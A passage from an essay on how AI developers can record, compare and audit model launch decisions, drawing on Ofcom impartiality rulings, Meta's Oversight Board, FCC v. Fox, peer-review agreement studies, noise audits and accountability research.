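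An earlier Ofcom ruling, *Saturday Morning with Esther and Phil* (2023), shows that a studio panel is not always enough. Two Conservative MPs had interviewed the Conservative Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, before his spring Budget. Two panellists discussed the interview, and the presenters challenged Hunt repeatedly, but nearly everyone wanted lower taxes and disagreed only about how soon. Ofcom found a breach because the programme gave almost no attention to views from outside the Conservative Party.

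| | Tice | Braverman | Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenter | Former Brexit Party politician | Conservative MP | Two Conservative MPs |
| Subject | Immigration | Immigration | Budget |
| Complaints | 1 | 1,697 | 45 |
| Opposing case | One brief challenge from the presenter | Statements from critics, then two critics in the studio | A few brief remarks in a panel discussion |
| Result | Breach | Not pursued | Breach |

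The reasons explain most of the difference. People who disagreed with Braverman had time to argue their case in her programme, but not in the other two. The comparison also makes two less creditable explanations less likely. If Ofcom had been responding to the number of complaints, it would have pursued the Braverman programme first. If it had been favouring the governing party, it would probably have let the Hunt interview pass.

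Ofcom criticised Daubney for dismissing opposing views, but its reasons in the Braverman case quote the two critics at length and almost nothing that Anderson said in reply. Readers can see that Anderson let the critics speak, but not whether he treated their views any better than Daubney treated his opponents'. Ofcom could have made this clear in a paragraph comparing the two programmes. Neither decision mentions the other, and Ofcom says only that it assesses each programme on its facts, so readers have to work out which facts mattered.

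### The missing half of the collection

Ofcom published its reasons in the Braverman case "exceptionally", because of the public interest in politicians working as presenters. It usually doesn't publish its reasons when it decides not to investigate, so outsiders can study programmes that failed much more easily than those that passed.

Ofcom later declined to investigate a GB News interview with Donald Trump. According to The New World's *Toothless Ofcom lets GB News off the hook again*, an Ofcom spokesperson said that nobody had challenged Trump's views during the interview but that a studio panel had offered other perspectives. That resembles Ofcom's reason in the Braverman case. But the Hunt programme had a panel too, and the spokesperson's short statement does not show whether the Trump discussion was more like the Braverman panel or the Hunt panel.

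Courts can sometimes make a regulator defend a refusal. In November 2026 a High Court judge allowed the campaign group Good Law Project to challenge Ofcom's refusal to investigate programmes on TalkTV, according to the group's own account, *WIN* (2026). For an AI developer, the decisions missing from the record are usually the launches it stopped, which the public never sees. Its collection of earlier decisions should include those as well as the launches it approved over an objection.

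### Six decisions with the same mistake

Precedents can also entrench a mistake. In March 2024 Ofcom ruled that five GB News programmes had broken its rule against politicians presenting news programmes. It excused a sixth, in which the Conservative MP Jacob Rees-Mogg reported as an eyewitness on a security incident at Buckingham Palace (Digital TV Europe, *Ofcom GB News broke impartiality rules but no sanction*, 2024). Ofcom had an understandable reason for treating the sixth differently, so the decisions would have passed a consistency check.

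All the decisions depended on a misreading of the rule, which Ofcom had applied to news items inside current affairs programmes. In February 2025 the High Court held that a programme cannot be both a news programme and a current affairs programme, and that the rule covers only news programmes. The court quashed two of the decisions. Ofcom also withdrew the other three breach decisions and the one excusing Rees-Mogg, according to its updated statement (Ofcom, 2025). It was right to do so, since leaving those decisions in place would have preserved the mistake.

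Ofcom then consulted on changing the rule, separately from any ruling on a particular programme. It proposed extending the ban to news in any type of programme. In October 2025 Ofcom (2025) said it would keep the old wording, partly because broadcasters feared the new wording would in effect ban politicians from presenting anything. It issued clearer guidance instead.

Some critics think this left the standard too weak. In *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, Barnett (2026) argues that Ofcom invented the distinction between news and current affairs without any basis in law. The High Court's judgment counts against the legal part of that complaint. But Barnett also cites two former Ofcom executives who analysed a week of GB News evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects covered were news events of the day. If so, a channel can avoid the stricter rule by putting the news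 into a discussion programme, and Ofcom could apply the distinction consistently but still protect viewers badly.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Ofcom has legal powers over broadcasters, but no outside body has such powers over most launch decisions. The social media company Meta is a closer comparison because it created its own reviewer, the Oversight Board, which examines decisions to remove or allow posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that it checks each decision against Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments, and publishes a ruling that Meta must implement. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a study in a Harvard law journal, points out that these rulings look like a court's but "technically bind no one". Both descriptions are fair, because Meta's duty to follow the rulings comes from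 its own promise.

Under the Board's charter, an earlier decision is highly persuasive when the facts and policies are substantially similar. This matters because platforms make thousands of content decisions every day, as Chu (2026) notes in *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight*, and the Board can review only a tiny fraction of them. Its rulings therefore have little effect unless Meta applies them to similar posts, but the charter requires Meta only to consider whether doing so is feasible.

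The evidence on the Board's consistency is thin. A former member of Meta's content policy team analysed more than 100 of the Board's cases and found mixed results for free expression, according to *New report analyzing Meta's Oversight Board finds mixed impact advancing free expression* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *Oversight Board's mixed bag decisions*, also from Cato, calls the Board's view of free expression "limited and inconsistent". But measuring how far the Board protects speech doesn't show whether it is consistent, since a board could restrict speech very consistently. A better test would compare cases with similar facts and different results, as with the three interviews.

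Meta can also reject the policy recommendations that accompany the rulings. The Board reports that Meta has carried out or made progress on most of them. This is only modest evidence of influence, because the Board counts translating a policy into another language the same as rewriting it.

Meta can also change the rules that the Board interprets. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful conduct and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. In April the Board complained that Meta had acted hastily and had published no evidence that it had first assessed the effects on human rights.

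### Changing a standard just before it matters

US administrative law has a rule for such changes. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters, did not usually treat a single passing swear word as indecent. In 2004 it changed its policy, and it then found that Fox had broken the indecency rules by broadcasting two awards shows, in 2002 and 2003, on which celebrities had sworn. It imposed no penalty, but Fox sued.

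In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled for the FCC and held that an agency may change its policy if the law permits the new one and the agency has good reasons for it. The agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) put it, an agency can't simply disregard rules that are still on the books. The agency need not prove that the new reasons are better than the old ones, but it may have to explain more if the new policy contradicts facts it found earlier or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

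Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought an agency should explain why its new policy is sensible and also why it no longer accepts the reasons behind the old one. When the case returned to the Court in 2012, the Court set aside the findings against Fox because the broadcasts came before the change and Fox had no fair warning of it.

Suppose a developer has promised to delay any launch if the model encourages a harmful plan in at least three of ten reruns. A new model does so in four, and the developer raises the limit to five. Under the majority's rule in *Fox*, it might need only to admit the change and give a respectable reason, such as that three failures in ten could easily be chance. The Court assumed that an agency that knowingly changes a policy believes the new one is better, but a developer may have raised its limit only because it wants to launch.

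Breyer's version therefore suits a developer better. Users, customers and governments may also have relied on the published limit, for instance by not demanding a stricter one. A developer that revises a safety standard just before a case that would breach it should:

- publish the old and new wording together, with the date, and call it a change, not a clarification
- say what the old standard would have required for the pending launch
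- answer the original reasons for the old standard and say what the company has learned since
- have someone with no stake in the launch approve the change
- apply the new standard only to later launches, or record the pending one as an exception to the old standard

Outsiders should also ask whether anyone proposed the change before the result was known. If a memo dated January argues that three in ten is too strict, the company can plausibly say that the March result did not prompt the idea. A change proposed the day after the result may still be right, but it needs much stronger reasons. The same questions apply to Anthropic's changes to its thresholds.

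### A procedure for launch decisions

A developer can build its own collection of past decisions with a spreadsheet and about an hour's work per launch. The developer should index each decision by facts that affect the risk, such as what the testers noticed, who could be harmed and whether users could spot the fault. "Major update" is a poor entry because readers can't tell from it why the decision was hard.

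Quint's record compared version 7.2 only with the curt 6.8, which is an easy precedent to dismiss. Suppose the index also contains two closer cases:

| Version | What testers noticed | Could users spot the mistake? | Decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | It invented medical references. | Rarely | Delayed five weeks | A fix removed most of the fault. |
| 6.3 | It sounded too sure about visa rules. | Yes, because the official page appeared beside each answer | Launched to everyone | Users reported 14 errors, none of which caused serious harm. |
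| 6.8 | It was curt. | The fault was only in its manner | Launched to everyone | A few users complained. |

Hart, who has less at stake in the launch than Quint, looks for the closest case on each side. Version 5.9 is the best precedent for waiting, and 6.3 is the best for launching. Quint then has to state the difference that matters. She could write, "We launched 6.3 because users could check its answers at once. Coding customers can do that with 7.2 by running the code, but someone asking about a dose usually can't." Both precedents then support her decision to launch only to coding customers.

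That sentence also commits the company. If version 7.4 sounds overconfident about tax and users can't easily check its answers, the next manager must delay it or explain why tax is different. If she thinks Quint's distinction is mistaken, she can propose a new standard, but she should record it in a separate dated entry with its own reasons, so that readers don't mistake it for an unusual set of facts. As with the *Chenery* rule, her reasons must be the ones she relied on at the time.

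The last column helps the company avoid repeating a mistake. If the company learns that 6.3 led people to miss visa deadlines, it should mark that decision as one not to follow and recheck every later decision that relied on it, as Ofcom did with its six rulings. It should also compare each launch with both the oldest and the latest relevant cases, to catch the kind of gradual drift Vaughan found at NASA.

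A decision about new technology may have no close precedent. Suppose the assistant can now make phone calls for its users. No earlier version could, but one might have sent emails, which also reach strangers and are hard to take back. Indexing past decisions by risk would turn up the email case, which indexing by product feature might miss.

Sometimes even the nearest case will be too different to help. A manager who wants more discretion may claim this too readily, so Hart should list the three nearest cases and explain why each one is too different. The company should then write a full record and set an early review date, because it will be setting the first precedent for that kind of launch when it has the least experience with it.

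## Testing whether different judges agree

An index of past decisions can show that a company treated two similar launches differently, but not whether other people would have made the same decision from the same file. To test that, the company has to give one file to two groups that don't confer and compare their answers. This checks whether the judges agree without scoring the model. Scientists have run such tests on peer review for decades, because journals, conferences and funders can easily send the same work to several people.

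### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences on machine learning. In 2014 the two scientists who chaired its selection of papers randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

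| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%. The same table shows that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and other researchers reacted more strongly to this figure. The overall agreement looks much better because it includes 101 papers that both committees rejected.

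NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and did not tell the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of them. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. Once again, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. The conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but its decisions had not become noticeably more arbitrary.

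For 24 of the papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite verdicts. A developer should therefore be careful about treating a unanimous panel as proof that the answer was obvious.

Agreement was worst on rare verdicts. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. A tester's safety concern is closer to an ethics flag than to an acceptance, because both require someone to notice something unusual and then decide whether it is serious enough to report.

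The organisers later showed the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and heard back about 99 of the 203. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. Some disputes arose because one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

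Reviewers seem to miss many issues. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke the 2021 reviews into separate claims and found that the other committee had also raised only about a third of them. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of similar reviewers would eventually raise. Much of the disagreement therefore probably starts before reviewers weigh a paper's faults, because they are thinking about different ones.

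### Low agreement among good applications

Journal reviewers agree even less than conference committees. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Many of the studies measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.17. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, which suggests that small studies that find low agreement often go unpublished.

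In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. Even reviewers who listed the same number of strengths and weaknesses did not give similar scores.

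Pier's result doesn't show that reviewers can't tell strong applications from weak ones, although other writers have cited it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that the NIH had funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. Two teachers can agree about which pupils are strong and still rank the top five differently. When Erosheva and her co-authors analysed applications of every quality, they got reliability estimates above 0.6, which they consider good. Pier's result is still a problem for a funder that has to choose among strong applications.

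The mix of launch decisions would affect the results in the same way. If a developer tests its judges only on its hardest decisions, the judges will seem unreliable, and if it adds fifty routine fixes, they will seem very reliable. The developer should include both kinds and report how many of each it used.

Agreement can also fall when the judges haven't changed. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviewers' ratings. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two reviewers' first opinions of a paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.22 in 2025. Reviewers of the same paper gave scores about as far apart as before, but more papers were bunched near the cutoff.

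Close scores can be just as misleading. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied four Norwegian funders, using a dataset of 134,991 reviews. At the funder whose reviewers gave the most similar scores to the same application, a single review was less reliable than at the other three, at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nearly all of that funder's applications got similar scores, so even small disagreements could change their order. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reports good agreement on 24,897 European proposals, because reviewers' scores typically lay about 5 points from the proposal's average on a 100-point scale. Whether 5 points is small depends on how far apart the proposals' scores were.

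### Noise audits

Most professionals never learn how a colleague would have handled their cases. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend a noise audit, in which an organisation gives many of its professionals the same realistic cases to judge independently. The audit measures noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. An organisation can do this without knowing the right answer, which makes the method attractive for launch decisions.

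Their best-known audit took place at an insurance company. In an interview quoted by Conversable Economist (2019), Kahneman recalled that about 50 people read each invented case, such as a financial firm that wanted cover against fraud, and put a dollar value on it. For each pair of underwriters, the auditors divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. If one underwriter sets a premium of $10,000 and another sets $17,600, the difference is 55% of the average.

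That was in fact the median for the company's underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median was 43%. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%.

The Conversation reports that Kahneman thinks diversity of opinion is desirable in many situations, but not in a system that is supposed to speak with one voice. An AI developer wants its testers to try different things and notice different faults, but it doesn't want the launch decision to depend on which manager is available.

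*Noise* distinguishes three sources of variation. Some judges are always stricter than others (level noise), some are strict only about particular kinds of case (pattern noise), and the same judge may decide the same case differently on another day (occasion noise). Hesselberg and colleagues found that correcting for level noise, each reviewer's habitual leniency or severity, would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, perhaps because they noticed more points on which informed people differ.

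For large decisions, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein mainly recommend splitting the decision into separate assessments and leaving the overall judgment until the end. For a model launch, one person might assess how much harm a suspected fault could do, another how often it appears, and another whether users could spot it. Each person compares the model with earlier ones without seeing the other assessments. The group meets only after the assessments are finished, discusses them one at a time, and then decides. Without this separation, an early impression that the model is "basically fine" can influence how people read all the evidence.

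The group doesn't add up the assessments. Kahneman tried something similar as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he asked interviewers to rate recruits on six traits separately, then close their eyes and give an overall rating. This intuitive rating predicted recruits' performance about as accurately as the sum of the six ratings. Most of the evidence for separate assessments comes from research on interviews like these, but a launch is a much rarer and stranger decision than choosing a recruit.

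A shared checklist can also help by drawing judges' attention to the same faults. Liu and colleagues built one from past reviews and tried it on 20 people who were ranking papers. It roughly halved their error, measured against the conference's own ranking. But all the judges may then overlook whatever the checklist leaves out.

### Two panels and twenty launch files

Suppose a developer takes 20 of its past launch files and removes the decision, the reasons for it and everything that happened afterwards, so that readers can't copy the answer or use hindsight. It then gives all 20 files to two panels of three people. Both panels say, for each file, whether they would launch the model or hold it back.

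| | Panel B would hold | Panel B would launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A would hold | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Panel A would launch | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The panels agree on 3 + 11 = 14 files, so their raw agreement is 70%. Some of that would happen by luck. Each panel holds 6 of the 20 files, or 30%, and launches the other 70%. If each picked its files at random at those rates, the chance of agreement on any one file would be:

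- both hold: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- both launch: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- total: 0.58, or 58%

Cohen's kappa compares how far the panels beat chance with how far they could have beaten it:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.12 / 0.42 ≈ 0.29

A score of 0.29 means the panels got 29% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the 2014 NeurIPS committees and 0.34 for the 2021 committees, so 0.29 would not be unusual for experts, but it isn't reassuring either.

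Safety reviewers should look more closely at the launches that at least one panel would hold. There are 9 of these among the 20, and both panels would hold only 3 of them. Most of the 70% agreement comes from the 11 launches that worried neither panel. If the company had let either panel decide alone, it would have released three models that the other panel wanted to stop.

Statisticians disagree about how to correct for chance agreement. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, argues that kappa has made peer review look less reliable than it is, and that alternatives such as one by the statistician Kilem Gwet are better. On our 20 files, Gwet's formula puts chance agreement at 42% instead of 58%, which raises the result from 0.29 to 0.48. A company could publish only the figure that suited it, so it should publish the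 table as well.

Twenty files are too few to estimate agreement precisely, whichever formula the company uses. Kappa would have been 0.43 if Panel B had held one more of the files that Panel A held, and 0.13 if it had launched one of the three that both panels held. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.75 (which most people would call good agreement).

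To narrow that to within 0.1 either way, the company would need about 400 files, which would take 80 years at five launches a year. Even NeurIPS had this problem in 2014, with 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence could estimate how often the committees agreed on acceptances only from the 40 or so papers that each had accepted, so the estimate had a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

The test also doesn't show whether different testers would find the same faults, because both panels read the same file and see only what the original testers recorded. Reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different issues, so two complete teams, each with its own testers, would probably agree less often than these panels did. The company can check this by giving a new model to two groups of testers who don't talk to each other and comparing the faults they report.

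### What agreement can't show

Researchers who analyse interviews often have two people label, or "code", the same passages, and report kappa, a measure of their agreement, to show that the labels are sound. Braun and Clarke object that a high kappa may show only that the coders learned to label in the same way. If a supervisor teaches two students to code every complaint about a hospital as "anger", the students will agree perfectly but miss that some patients were frightened. Barbour thought it was more useful to examine what coders disagreed about than to measure how often they agreed.

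Some people who study peer review also caution that agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their judgments are good. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who thought that too much agreement is a sign that the process "is *not* working well", because the reviewers may be too alike. An editor who pairs a specialist with a generalist will get less agreement but may get better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that agree perfectly but choose badly because both accept the papers with the most references. They also found that reviewers' scores for the papers accepted in 2014 had no significant correlation with the papers' later citation counts.

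The worry about shared training applies even more directly to AI judges. *APRES (2026)*, a study of an AI system that reviews and revises papers, found that different language models disagreed with one another less than the human NeurIPS committees had. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share the same blind spots. A company that replaced its two panels with two language models might therefore learn less from the comparison, even if kappa rose.

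Discussion can also produce empty agreement, where the consensus depends on who is on the panel. Carnes and Pier (2017) presented results from mock NIH panels, using a measure of agreement that works much like kappa. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

These objections are right about what agreement proves, but disagreement still needs an explanation. Readers may learn from two researchers' different readings of the same interviews, whereas a company must either launch a model or hold it back. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that grant reviewers may differ for good reasons. They still argue that if swapping the reviewers would reverse a decision, the process is unreliable, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

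According to Hill, the philosopher Carole Lee, one of Erosheva's co-authors, thinks that reviewers can legitimately differ and that averaging their scores too early discards the reasons. But she also thinks low agreement can make the outcome depend on whose perspective happened to count. Lee would therefore look at how reviewers settle their differences. This approach seems right for a developer, which can ask both panels why they disagreed.

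### Reading the files that split the panels

The most useful result of the invented test is the list of six files on which the panels split. Someone who sat on neither panel should read both sets of reasons and find out where they part. The answers might look like this:

| Why the panels split | Files | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| One panel overlooked a conversation in the file. | 2 | It puts the most worrying conversations at the front of future files. |
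| They read "serious harm" differently. One counted financial loss and the other didn't. | 2 | It rewrites the standard before the next launch. |
| Both thought it was a close call. | 1 | It accepts that either decision was reasonable. |
| They agreed on the facts but not on how much risk users should bear. | 1 | It asks the executive responsible to choose, and to write down why. |

Only the first two rows describe mistakes that the company can fix by writing better files or clearer rules. More training might make the panels in the last row agree, but it would hide a choice about risk that somebody ought to defend openly.

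With 20 files, a person can spot the disagreements by eye. Funders with thousands of applications need a faster method, and *Peer Review of Grant Applications* (Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues, 2011) offers a simple statistical way to find applications whose reviews conflict enough to need discussion. The company should also read a few of the 11 files that both panels would launch, especially any where users later reported harm, because both panels may have missed the same fault.

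It should not set a target for kappa. If managers had to reach 0.6, they could let the panels talk beforehand, choose people who think alike or add plenty of easy files. They could also become reluctant to hold anything, since two panels that launch all 20 models agree 100% of the time. (Kappa would then be undefined, because chance agreement would also be 100%.)

Judges' honest efforts to agree can make their decisions worse, so a rise in agreement is not in itself an improvement. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar changes in the scores without giving the simulated reviewers any new information. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation didn't include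 the corrections that real discussion can bring, so it doesn't show that reviewers should stop talking.

A developer can repeat the test every year or two with different files and compare the reasons for the disagreements. If the panels still disagree about "serious harm" after the developer has rewritten it, the new wording hasn't worked, even if kappa has gone up.

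## How documented judgment turns into ritual or a hidden score

Suppose Quint's company adopts locked records, outside reviewers and repeated panels, and two years later tells its board that every launch has a complete record, signed on time. The launches may be no safer than before. Managers may have learned which sentences satisfy Hart, testers may have stopped writing down hunches they can't defend, and someone may have begun averaging the ratings. Other professions have had similar problems, and the records often show signs of them.

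### Complete records of skipped work

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) examines the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals and universities. An auditor can't watch every operation or lecture, so she checks the organisation's own system for controlling quality. The organisation then builds a system she can check, with forms, committees and signatures. Sometimes a special unit deals with the auditor while everyone else works as before, which Power calls decoupling. In other organisations the audit changes the work itself, which he calls colonisation.

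He drew examples from British universities. In the 1990s, one national body audited their procedures for assuring teaching quality, while another inspected the teaching itself. Meanwhile, national research assessments relied on peer review but gave academics less reason to review one another's papers, edit books or organise conferences, because that work earned little credit.

Power's book interprets institutions and does not measure how often this happens, but studies of surgical checklists offer harder evidence. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate in eight hospitals fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgical teams began using a safety checklist. Ontario later made its hospitals publish how often they completed such a checklist, and the hospitals reported rates above 90%. But a 2014 study of 101 of those hospitals by Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths.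 Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, but some teams may also have ticked boxes without doing the checks. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed full completion of the checks due before the first cut. No team did all 13 checks, and the average was 4.

Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, adds that people who produce an audit trail become inclined to keep producing one. But he does not think auditing inevitably undermines good work, and says it can add value.

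One warning sign in launch records is the same wording in files about quite different faults. Another is that every record is complete but the decisions never change. Like Levy, the company can compare a few randomly chosen records with what happened. It could check the logs to see whether Osei used version 7.2 for six hours, though not whether he was paying attention. The company should also drop any field that nobody has ever used to question or change a decision.

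### Reasons chosen for their readers

A conscientious expert can also produce a misleading record, because she is writing for people who don't share her training. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, builds on a complaint by another philosopher, Onora O'Neill, that demands for transparency encourage evasion. Nguyen's argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
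2. Non-experts have no access to many of the experts' actual reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. That pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Some reasoning, such as a check on a climate model, is fully written down, but only a specialist can assess it. Other reasons are tacit, as when a paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is ill. Nguyen accepts that experts can often explain themselves if they try, but the argument requires only that some important part of their skill is hard to explain.

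The distortion can take three forms, which Nguyen calls deception, limitation and guidance. One example is the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government funder that members of Congress criticised for backing plays with poor box-office returns. Its officials could choose plays on merit and invent a commercial reason afterwards (deception). They could consider only plays likely to sell reasonably well, and choose among those on merit (limitation). Or they could start choosing plays for their likely sales (guidance).

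The same could happen to a tester who finds a model slightly off. She might give as her reason a small dip in a test score that didn't really worry her, or report only faults that the company's written policy already names. Eventually she might stop looking for anything else, which is the hardest change to detect because her notes would match the final record. The company can compare her recent notes with her older ones, and it should accept "I can't explain this yet" as a valid entry. A careless tester could use that phrase to avoid explaining her concerns, so somebody should follow up on such entries and count how many led to a fault.

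Nguyen thinks review by other experts would help, because the harm grows with the distance between the expert and her overseer. But experts have narrow specialities, and every team has its own shared experience. A reviewer from METR may know a great deal about language models and still miss what a tester means when she says a model reminds her of an old version. The public must also decide whether to trust the reviewers. If it demands that they justify everything in plain terms, they come under the same pressure as the testers.

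This doesn't make expert review pointless. A reviewer who understands most of a tester's reasons distorts them less than a reader who understands none.

Nguyen's argument is also weakest where the decision depends on something the experts don't know. The paper discusses COMPAS, software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developers had to choose between ideas of fairness, and skill in machine learning didn't qualify them to make that choice. Technical skill doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept either. A developer can therefore let testers write technical notes for other experts, but it should explain its choice about risk in words plain enough for anyone to understand and dispute.

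### Thinking up a defence

People also reason differently once they have taken a side. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their views to another participant. The researchers described this person as liberal, described them as conservative, or didn't mention their politics. Participants listed their thoughts either before or after committing to a position.

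People who knew their listener's politics tended to shift their views towards the listener's. Those who didn't know, and had not yet committed to a position, considered more sides of the question and anticipated objections. Being accountable led people who had already committed to a position to spend most of their effort defending it.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and identified the conditions in which accountability encourages self-criticism. People need to know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their opinions. These conditions aren't met when a manager answers to a chief executive who has already announced a launch date, because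 the manager knows what the executive wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead managers to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it was not the most accurate.

A manager may invent reasons without realising it. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and asked people why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. People detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the other cases they explained a choice they had never made, and some mentioned details that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

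Locking the record before launch doesn't help if the manager made up her mind a week before she opened the file. A reviewer should be suspicious if the decisive reason appears in none of the earlier notes, or if the evidence against the decision is all trivial. If the manager writes a reflexive note about her expectations before she sees any results, it should include what would change her mind. She might still hide that she had already decided, but she would have to contradict a dated statement to ignore bad results.

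Fear of blame can also make people too cautious. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialities with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests. A tester who expects blame for every missed fault may start to flag everything, so the records would show more warnings but no more confirmed faults.

### Judging the process or the result

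A company can ask people to answer for how they decided (process accountability) or for what happened (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, explain that process accountability worked better in most laboratory studies. People who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly and were less likely to keep spending on a failing project.

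But most of these studies did not tell participants what their evaluators considered a good method, so the safest course was to think carefully. Employees usually know the approved method and can follow it without thinking. If the decision turns out badly, they can say they followed best practice. The tone of the request for an explanation may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast an order to "justify/defend your views" with a request to help the listener understand them, though researchers have not fully tested how much such wording changes judgments.

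In the largest experiment, holding people accountable for outcomes produced more accurate forecasts than holding them accountable for process. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month forecasting contest with 1,850 people and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned people to be held accountable for accuracy, for process or for both, and averaged each group's forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. The outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. But the process group's written explanations helped other forecasters more.

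The process group was also scored. Half of the score came from other forecasters' ratings of people's explanations, and half from counts of forecasts per question, links in the explanations, clicks on news stories and comments written. Chang and colleagues did not tell the forecasters exactly which items they counted, so the forecasters could not easily game them. But the experiment still compared two scores, so it doesn't show how people would do if an experienced reviewer questioned them about their reasons.

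*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments, including this one, and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability worked better for complex tasks, and process accountability worked better for simple ones, but results still varied widely within each type of task. The data also have a problem, because the paper lists exactly the same group sizes for two unrelated experiments, and its listed participants add up to 1,362 rather than the 1,080 it reports.

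Smaller studies help explain the pattern. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability worked better than outcome accountability when each clue counted separately, but not when people had to judge how the clues fitted together. A vibe check seems closer to the second kind of task. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) found that having to explain their judgments did not affect people's accuracy.

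A developer can choose the kind of accountability that suits the evidence it has. It can score its testers on their many small forecasts, but a manager who approves five launches a year produces too few results for a useful score, and luck affects each one. Reviewers should therefore question her about her reasons, preferably before she commits to a decision.

### Words turned back into points

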